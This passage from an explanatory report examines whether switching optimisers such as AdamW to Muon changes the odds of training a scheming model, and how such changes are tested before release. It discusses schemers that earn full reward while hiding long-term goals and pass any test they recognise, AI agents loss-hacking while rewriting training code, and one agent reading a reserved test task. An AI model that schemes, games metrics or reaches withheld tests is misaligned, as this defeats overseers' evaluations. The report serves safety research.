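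Training can close this gap by correcting the goal, which may take many small adjustments, or by extending the existing proxy far into the future, which Hubinger considers the shorter route. A model whose goal is to collect gold coins for all time, and which understands its situation, has a reason to earn full reward now and collect coins later.

Carlsmith takes the argument seriously but raises several objections. Gradient descent makes small changes, each of which has to increase reward, and caring about coins over a slightly longer period may not increase reward until the period is long enough to motivate scheming. Early training also rewards goals close to the intended one, so correcting them may be a smaller change than Hubinger supposes. And if a model's goals are a tangle of habits instead of one separate component, redirecting all of them towards the distant future would take a lot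 of work. On the other hand, so many long-term goals could motivate scheming that one of them may be close to the model's existing goals.

Neither author analyses a change of optimiser, but such a change could affect this argument in two ways. The first is by changing the order in which a model learns things. Muon learns weak patterns earlier than gradient descent does, so a model trained with it might correct a proxy sooner if only rare examples expose the proxy's faults. But the model might also learn about the training process sooner, if that knowledge comes from rare examples, so we cannot tell which would speed up more.

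The optimiser also affects which change counts as easy. Carlsmith uses "nearest" to mean the change that SGD would make, which is roughly the one in the steepest direction. That direction depends on the optimiser, as in the earlier two-weight example. Suppose a model is 5 points short of full reward. Correcting its goal gains 2 points per unit of change, and extending the goal's time horizon gains 1.

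| Optimiser | Units of correction | Units of extension | Share of the gap closed by extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2 | 1 | 20% |
| Sign descent | 1.67 | 1.67 | 33% |

If extending the horizon were the more rewarding change, its share would be 80% with gradient descent and 67% with sign descent. Nobody knows the real rates, so we can't conclude from this example that either optimiser is safer. Carlsmith suspects that extending the horizon slightly gains no reward. If so, the gradient for that change is zero, and neither optimiser would start making it.

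### Arguments from the finished model

Other arguments are about which kind of finished model training favours, regardless of the path it takes. Hubinger compares models by simplicity, meaning how much information it takes to specify them, and by speed, meaning how much computation they need to produce an answer. A model with the intended goal has to encode that goal, which may be complicated. A schemer can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and use its general knowledge to work out what training rewards, but this extra reasoning makes it slower.

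Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more, because a strong preference for fast, small models makes them generalise worse. Carlsmith expects the opposite and estimates that a schemer would save few weights. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up about a million weights, or a millionth of the model. A schemer needs most of these concepts anyway to understand its training, so it saves only the weights needed to connect one of them to its motives.

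How much the optimiser matters depends on why training would favour simplicity or speed. They may help only by freeing capacity that the model can use to earn more reward. In that case, the best possible model is the same for every optimiser, though some optimisers may get closer to it than others. Alternatively, training may favour simple models even when the reward is equal. Then the optimiser matters directly, because each one keeps a different measure of the weights small. None of these measures is the same as the simplicity of a goal.

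The optimiser might also affect whether a schemer could keep its goal. Once a model earns full reward by scheming, any suitable long-term goal would earn the same reward. Hubinger concludes that the model's goal then stays fixed, apart from changes caused by regularisation such as weight decay. Carlsmith thinks the model's goal could drift from one suitable goal to another, which would remove a common reason to scheme.

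AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks a weight that receives no gradient to about 37% of its size over 100,000 steps. If the weight's gradient is only noise, SGD moves the weight in proportion to that noise, whereas Adam rescales even faint noise into substantial steps. Goals might therefore drift more under Adam, but the weights that encode a goal probably also serve other purposes that keep them from changing much.

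### Counting possible goals

The counting argument is meant to work without any of these details. Few goals lead a non-scheming model to full reward, because each has to closely match what training rewards. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for all time and still earn full reward, as long as scheming is a good strategy for getting them. Many more possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn full reward, so training will probably produce a schemer.

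Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it, because the more numerous kind of option is not always the one chosen. Someone whose area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one may still go to a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, that there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should give that outcome substantial probability unless we have reason to think training avoids it.

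In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that we can learn little from a count of possible solutions unless we know how likely training is to reach each one. They compare the counting argument with one about overfitting. A task with ten yes/no inputs has 1,024 possible cases. If a network is trained on 500 of them, there are more than 10¹⁵⁷ ways to label the remaining 524, and only one is entirely correct. If every labelling were equally likely, we would expect the network to do no better than guessing on new cases, yet networks often learn the rule and do much better.

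The comparison defeats the strict argument, which treats every possible goal as equally likely. It is less clear how well it works against the hazy version. Defenders of counting point out that engineers had to find methods that avoid overfitting, and that nobody can yet claim to have methods that avoid scheming. A held-out test also reveals overfitting, whereas a schemer would try to pass any test it recognised. *counting arguments in ai safety* allows for this by limiting the general argument to cases where there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome.

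The coin experiment gives some support to both sides. The agent acquired a simple goal closely tied to its training, rather than a random one. We would expect this if the bias of training matters more than the vast number of possible goals. But that bias did not lead the agent to the goal its trainers intended.

Belrose and Pope's objection makes the choice of optimiser more important. The number of possible scheming goals is the same for SGD, AdamW and Muon, so counting alone cannot predict any difference between them. If the optimisers' biases determine which goal a model acquires, changing the optimiser could change that goal for better or worse.

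### Which observations would decide the matter?

A direct test would be to train many models with different seeds and optimisers until they earn equal reward, then put them in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different actions, such as a game in which the coin has been moved.

| Goals across seeds | Goals across optimisers | Most natural explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same | The same | The task, data and architecture determine the goal |
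| The same | Different | The optimiser's bias determines the goal |
| Mixed | Mixed in the same proportions | Initial weights or chance matter, but the optimiser does not |
| Mixed | Mixed in different proportions | The optimiser changes the odds of each goal |

If separate runs produce different goals, the experimenter could also start several new runs from each of several half-trained models. If early training had settled the goal, runs from the same half-trained model would share it. If their goals vary as much as those of separate runs, something later in training decides the outcome. Many different goals unrelated to the task would support the counting argument, while a few goals close to the task would support Belrose and Pope.

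The test would need many runs per optimiser because it compares success rates. It would also work only for models whose behaviour reveals their goals. A capable schemer might seek the coin in every test, so agreement between such models would be weak evidence that they share a goal unless researchers could also examine their internal workings.

Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested parts of this question. Schreiber and Goldstein compared training runs with different random seeds, as did Zhao and colleagues. Zhao's runs formed distinct clusters, which Hebbar and Hubinger list as a sign of path dependence, but the clusters differed in ability. Neither study varied the optimiser or tested what a model would plan to bring about. The comparisons of SGD, Adam and Muon did vary the optimiser, but they used classifiers and text predictors, where the closest thing to a wrong goal is relying on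 a misleading pixel.

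## How are optimiser changes tested before deployment, and what do the tests miss?

Developers usually try a new optimiser on small models, use the results to estimate how it would perform at full size, and then use it for a single large training run. During that run they monitor the loss and the scores on standard benchmarks. They run most safety tests on the finished model. None of the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 includes a comparison with a full-size model trained on the same data with AdamW, so readers cannot tell how the change of optimiser affected the finished models' behaviour.

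### From small trials to the full-size run

Engineers can first test a change in a trial run, which uses a smaller model or less data than the full run. The Kimi Team discovered that attention scores grew under plain Muon in a trial model with 53 billion weights, and tested clipping on models with 3 billion. Imbue, an AI company, trained thousands of smaller models before it trained one with 70 billion weights. It reports that the large run succeeded at the first attempt, with minimal instability and no loss spikes.

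To predict the loss at full size, engineers fit a curve to the trials. For a given recipe, a language model's loss usually falls with the amount of computation C roughly as

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the unavoidable uncertainty of the text, and the trials supply estimates of A and α. Suppose that with AdamW the part of the loss above E falls by 20% for every tenfold increase in computation (α = 0.097). With Muon it starts 10% lower but falls by only 18% each time (α = 0.086). These invented rates would give:

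| Computation | Loss above E, AdamW | Loss above E, Muon | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trial) | 1.000 | 0.900 | Muon, by 10% |
| 10 (trial) | 0.800 | 0.738 | Muon, by 8% |
| 100 (trial) | 0.640 | 0.605 | Muon, by 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.410 | 0.407 | Muon, by less than 1% |
| 100,000 (full run) | 0.328 | 0.334 | AdamW, by 2% |

Muon has the lower loss in every trial but the higher loss in the full run. To predict this from the fitted curves, the engineers would have to reliably tell a fall of 18% from one of 20%, and variation between seeds could easily hide such a small difference. The best learning rate may also change with the model's size, so engineers have to extrapolate the settings as well as the loss.

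Even a perfect forecast of the loss leaves the model's behaviour open, and each stage of testing has a blind spot of its own:

| Stage | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Small trial runs | Crashes, bad settings, large differences in speed | Problems that need a larger model or a longer run |
| Loss during the full run | Spikes, stalls, overfitting | Different functions with equal loss |
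| Standard benchmarks | A broad loss of skill | Gains and losses that cancel out in the average |
| Safety tests on the final model | Failures on the kinds of request tested | Failures in other situations, or after compression or further training |

### Safety tests on the finished model

Developers test a model before releasing it, whichever optimiser they used. For example, Anthropic decided, based on its assessments of Claude Sonnet 5.5, to release the model with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. If a new optimiser made a model dangerous in a way that such tests measure, the developer would have a good chance of noticing, even without knowing the cause.

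However, the tests cover only what their designers anticipated. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when the company's staff began using a model trained for long-running tasks, they saw failures "not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations". The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. The account shows that a new way of training can produce failures that existing tests miss, although it does not link these failures to the optimiser.

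A model with a perfect test score can also fail on rare occasions in use. A model that wrongly answers 0.57% of harmful requests would have about a 5% chance of refusing every request in a test of 520, because 0.9943⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.05. At that failure rate, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers. Two optimisers could produce models that both score perfectly but differ tenfold in how often they fail in use.

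Some developers now test earlier too. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI wanted to assess how models behave, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. A developer could also use small runs to check whether a new optimiser changes behaviour, if the results carry over to the large model.

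### How well do trial results carry over?

Developers have had mixed results. Imbue succeeded, but Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* reports that changes that looked promising in small experiments sometimes failed to help at scale. Hugging Face also had to restart a training run after a trillion tokens.

A very large gain in a small experiment does not guarantee a gain at full size. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives an example from outside optimisation. AI agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

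A trial that compares only two small models, one trained with each optimiser, can miss an effect of the optimiser or suggest one that isn't there. Some behaviour, such as emergent misalignment, may appear mainly in larger models, and some abilities appear only with certain random seeds.

Short trials can also miss small effects that build up over many steps. In the earlier example of weight decay, AdamW shrank an unused weight to 37% of its original size over 100,000 steps. A trial of 5,000 steps with the same settings would leave it at 95%, so a problem caused by the shrinkage might not show.

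A full-size run can also use code that a trial on a single chip never runs. The full-size run spreads each weight matrix over many chips, but Muon needs the whole matrix to orthogonalise its update, so engineers have to write extra code that gathers the pieces or divides up the work.

Few developers could afford to compare optimisers by repeating the full-size run with each one. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its weights for each token, so training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰. One Kimi K2 run therefore takes as much computation as about 25,000 of these small runs.

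By the same arithmetic, small comparisons need little computation. Training twelve pairs of billion-weight models would use about a thousandth of the computation of one Kimi K2 run. Repeating runs of still smaller models takes almost no computation. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a forum post about quickly training a small image classifier, mentions 200 re-runs of a single solution.

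### Training code written by AI agents

AI agents can now propose changes to training code much faster than people can check them. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and do not represent real-world training speedups.

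In this task, the faster code had to pass "the same correctness checks", and Anthropic fixed the goal and the measures of success in advance. Anthropic doesn't specify what the checks measure. If they require the same weights up to rounding error, an agent cannot change the optimiser in any important way. If they require only the same loss, an agent could swap the update rule, pass every check and return a model that behaves differently.

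Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Optimizers*, let an agent rewrite the optimiser while the model trains. Their system, OPAL, uses Claude Opus 5.5 and works in a loop:

1. An analysis program, which the agent writes, collects measurements from the run, such as the size of each group's gradients or whether successive gradients point the same way.
2. The agent reads the measurements and decides whether to change anything.
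3. If so, it edits a second program, which contains the update rule for every group of weights.
4. Training uses the new rule from then on, until the agent's next decision.

Training can continue under the old rule while the agent makes a decision. In one set of runs, the edits took effect a median of 65 updates later. The agent made about 100 decisions in a run that trained the image generator LightningDiT. These decisions cost $6.42 in agent fees, on top of roughly $510 for computing.

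Many of the agents that started with AdamW switched the attention and feed-forward matrices to Muon. In the LightningDiT run, the agent switched 196 matrices at step 800 and scaled each Muon step to the size of the AdamW step it replaced.

The agent also made more specific edits. In one language model, it found that entries in the table that turns tokens into numbers had grown to about 15. At that size, the number format in use, bfloat16, can represent only multiples of 0.0625, so rounding would normally erase any update smaller than half of that. More updates would have been lost as the learning rate fell. The agent switched only this table to a more precise method.

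Bai and colleagues compared the results with standard recipes. The image measure, FID, compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower values are better throughout:

| Task | Measure | Fixed recipe | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic text, published recipe | Bits per sentence | 83.48 | 81.11 |
| Amharic text, tuned learning rate | Bits per sentence | 80.89 | 80.73 |
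| LightningDiT images, with guidance | FID | 2.18 | 1.83 |
| RAEv2-B images | FID | 3.39 | 3.19 |

Tuning the learning rate alone improved the Amharic model by 2.59 bits, slightly more than the agent did when it started from the published recipe. When the agent started from the tuned learning rate instead, it added only 0.16 bits. Bai and colleagues also found smaller gains on the original modded-nanogpt task, where many people had already tuned the recipe.

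These measures were also the standard for success. During a run, the agent relied on the loss and its own measurements. In the RAEv2-B run, for example, it alternated between two learning rates every few hundred updates and kept the one that lowered the loss faster. Such an agent would have no reason to reject an edit that lowered the loss by making the model rely on a misleading clue.

An agent might even lower the loss without improving the model. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels, is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 95%. Its average loss is 0.64. Scaling down its scores so that its choice always gets a probability of 80% lowers the loss to 0.50 without changing any answer. In one experiment, Bai and colleagues made the network normalise its scores to prevent "loss-hacking", by which they probably meant this kind of rescaling.

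That experiment does measure more than loss. The researchers trained an image classifier on 45,000 pictures, 4,500 of them wrongly labelled, and gave the agent a separate, correctly labelled set to check progress. At the end of training with plain AdamW, the network repeated the wrong label for all 4,500 pictures and scored 73.5% on the test set. The agent raised the learning rate in stages and averaged the weights, and its network repeated 4% of the wrong labels and scored 78.6%. Ordinary weight averaging, also chosen using the correctly labelled set, would have reached 77.5%, so most of the gain in accuracy did not require an agent.

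In another experiment, the agent had to handle four stretches of random images and labels. The first two lowered test accuracy by 50 and 66 points. The agent then wrote and tuned a filter that held back batches with unusually high loss. The third stretch lowered accuracy by only 12 points, and the fourth didn't lower it at all. With the fixed methods that clip gradients, accuracy still fell by 28 to 76 points each time.

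The repair is impressive, but the filter affects what the model learns. Rare, difficult examples can also have a high loss, and a filter that treated them as corrupted would stop the model from learning them. The average loss might hardly change, so an engineer reviewing such an edit should look at which examples it excludes.

Bai and colleagues ran most of their experiments once, and they note that the agent adds another source of uncertainty that may make training less reproducible. A second run with the agent could produce a different series of edits, so to reproduce a run, an engineer would need every version of the update rule and the exact step at which each took effect.

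### What agents must not be allowed to grade

*RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) used a similar system but carried lessons from one run to the next. A second agent studied finished runs and revised the instructions, advice and code library that the first agent would use. The training script, architecture, data order, loss, batch size and number of updates stayed fixed, so the agents could not improve their results by changing the task. Lu and colleagues also withheld the final score from the agent during each run.

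The system tried each new update rule for a short period and returned to the old rule if the new one caused a program error. This catches broken code but not a working optimiser that trains a bad model. Lu and colleagues tested a template from the library without an agent to adapt it, and it did well on the image generator the agents had developed it for. On an image classifier outside the training suite, it reached only 35% accuracy, compared with 56% for the original recipe. That run finished normally, so a check for program errors would not have caught the problem.

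The library also became more specialised over time. Lu and colleagues scored each task by how many standard deviations the result was above the original recipe's average. The average on the three tasks used to improve the system rose at every stage, but on three other machine-learning tasks it peaked early:

| Stage of development | Tasks used for improvement | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.48 | 8.71 |
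| Generation 1 | 11.49 | 9.75 |
| Generation 3 | 13.91 | 7.51 |
| Final | 14.33 | 8.23 |

The high scores partly reflect how little the original results varied. Five runs of a small language model with the original recipe had a standard deviation of only 0.008 in their loss, so a drop from 4.480 to 4.307 counts as more than 21 standard deviations. Such a score shows that the change isn't due to chance, but it doesn't measure how much the change matters.

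One trial did carry over well. The second agent trained a small image generator on an ordinary processor and found that Muon reduced its loss from 0.188 to 0.174. The agent recorded Muon as untested on the real task. When later agents used Muon there, the score rose from about 9 to 19. Lu and colleagues didn't repeat the run with Muon as the only change, so they can't be sure how much of the improvement it caused.

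Lu and colleagues also found it hard to keep the tests away from the agents. Before they restricted file access, one agent read the description of a task reserved for final testing, so they excluded that agent's library and another derived from it. A developer who lets agents design an optimiser should keep the release tests where the agents cannot access them, and should use different tests to select the optimiser and to approve it.

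### A plan for replacing AdamW with Muon

Suppose a developer wants to switch from AdamW to Muon and needs to know whether the new models behave differently in ways that matter. A reasonable plan would be:

1. **Set the limits.** For each test, decide how much worse the Muon models may be and how many runs to make, before training any of them.
2. **Tune both optimisers.** Give each the same number of trial runs, and choose the settings by held-out loss alone.
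3. **Train in pairs.** Give the two models in each pair the same initial weights and the same data in the same order. Use at least two model sizes, to see whether any difference grows.
4. **Match the models.** Save the weights often, and compare each pair at the same held-out loss. After fine-tuning, compare them at the same accuracy on a task whose answers a program can check.
5. **Compare individual answers** as well as average scores.
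6. **Run stress tests**, including misleading clues, misspelt text, rare facts and new combinations of familiar elements.
7. **Test safety three times**: after the same safety training, after compression to 4 bits, and after light fine-tuning on harmless data.
8. **Compare the internal representations**, and check any monitoring that depends on them.

The developer will not release the matched models. If Muon is faster, the released model will have been trained to a lower loss than the matched models. The developer should therefore also run the tests on the final weights, and keep the two sets of results separate.

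Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that average scores miss. If two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, they may fail on the same 200 or on 200 entirely different ones, so the number that only one model gets right can be anything from 0 to 400. Some of this disagreement comes from the random seed. If two AdamW models trained with different seeds typically differ on 150 questions, and an AdamW and a Muon model differ on 155, changing the optimiser adds little disagreement. If they differ on 250, the developer should find out which kinds of question changed.

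Safety tests need more than one measure. After fine-tuning models on general instructions, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured how often the models complied with unsafe requests and how often their responses were harmful. The two measures sometimes gave different results, because a model can answer an unsafe request with a warning or harmless general information. They also used an older language model, GPT-2, to estimate how coherent the answers were, which helps to catch the meaningless replies described earlier.

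For internal representations, one common measure is centred kernel alignment. The developer gives both models the same inputs and records the values in a layer, with one row per input and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's average, these form the matrices X and Y, and the similarity is

‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose each layer has one unit, and the first model's values on three inputs are 1, 0 and −1. If the second model's values are 2, 0 and −2, the similarity is 4²/(2 × 8) = 1. If they are 1, −2 and 1, it is 0. Changing the order of the units makes no difference, which avoids one of the problems with comparing weights directly.

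Networks can encode the same features differently, so low similarity isn't a fault in itself. It matters more when the developer relies on internal signals for safety. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's monitoring includes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates. A developer with such a system would have to fit the classifiers to the Muon models and check that they still catch as many violations.

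### An invented set of results

The figures below are invented. They represent 12 pairs of models compared at equal loss. A positive difference means the Muon models had the higher figure, and the range is a 95% confidence interval, in percentage points.

| Test | AdamW | Muon | Difference | Limit set beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark score | 61.4% | 61.6% | +0.2 (−0.3 to +0.7) | No more than 1 point lower | Pass |
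| Harmful requests answered | 2.1% | 2.0% | −0.1 (−0.6 to +0.4) | No more than 1 point higher | Pass |
| The same, after compression | 2.6% | 2.9% | +0.3 (−0.4 to +1.0) | No more than 2 points higher | Pass |
| The same, after light fine-tuning | 3.9% | 5.1% | +1.2 (−0.4 to +2.8) | No more than 2 points higher | Unclear |
| Correct answers despite a misleading clue | 70.2% | 63.9% | −6.3 (−8.9 to −3.7) | No more than 2 points lower | Fail |

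A test passes only if the whole range is within the limit, and fails only if the whole range is beyond it. This is stricter than testing for statistical significance. After light fine-tuning, the difference is not significant because its range includes zero, but the Muon models could still be up to 2.8 points worse. If the average difference stayed at 1.2 points, the developer would need about 40 pairs instead of 12 to bring the top of the range below the 2-point limit.

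The benchmark scores and the first safety test don't reveal the failure, so a developer who stopped there would release a model that is noticeably easier to mislead. Muon may still be usable. The developer could add training examples in which the clue is wrong and repeat the comparison, or decide that the problem is acceptable for the intended use and record why.

The full-size model is harder to test because there is only one. The developer can check whether its results continue the trend from the smaller Muon models. The developer can also repeat the safety training several times from the same pre-trained weights, which takes far less compute than repeating pre-training. These repeats show how much the results vary between safety training runs, but not how they would differ after another pre-training run.

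### Do the rules require new tests?

Safety rules for AI generally apply to a model, its capabilities or its release, so a new optimiser is examined as part of a new model. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and afterwards. A model trained with Muon would go through the same evaluations as one trained with AdamW. These evaluations protect against a model that crosses a danger threshold, but they do not require a comparison of the two training recipes.

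OpenAI's procedures in late 2026 depend on how widely people will use a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a research stage, an internal stage in which employees use the model for practical work, and external release. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also evaluates during training how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and studies what affects their ability to do so. It would make sense to include optimiser changes in those studies.

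OpenAI went further for reinforcement learning in September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Its "aspirational north star" for this documentation is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The proposal would apply to a frontier reinforcement learning run with a new optimiser, but developers have mainly adopted Muon for pre-training.

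The EU's AI Act sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes how companies can meet them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company handles these duties and those under California's frontier AI law. Its risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has released externally and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might evade oversight. The assessments concern catastrophic and systemic risks, so they would probably not cover a model that had only become easier to mislead, as in the invented results.

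According to a summary on the news site Blockport, *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to revise its safety report on a model "if a model's capabilities change through post-training" or if new integrations increase the risk. It also checks at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. By this description, OpenAI would have to revise the report if fine-tuning a released model with a different optimiser changed what the model can do. It is less clear whether a revision would be required if the capabilities stayed the same but the model's refusals became easier to remove.

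In the United States, a manufacturer of medical software that uses machine learning can seek advance authorisation for planned changes by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration. The plan describes the changes and how they will be made and tested, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

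A developer of language models could adopt the same arrangement voluntarily. In its plan, the developer would name the switch from AdamW to Muon, list the tests and limits, and state what happens if a model fails. An outside reviewer could then object to a missing stress test or a limit that is too lenient before the developer had seen any results.
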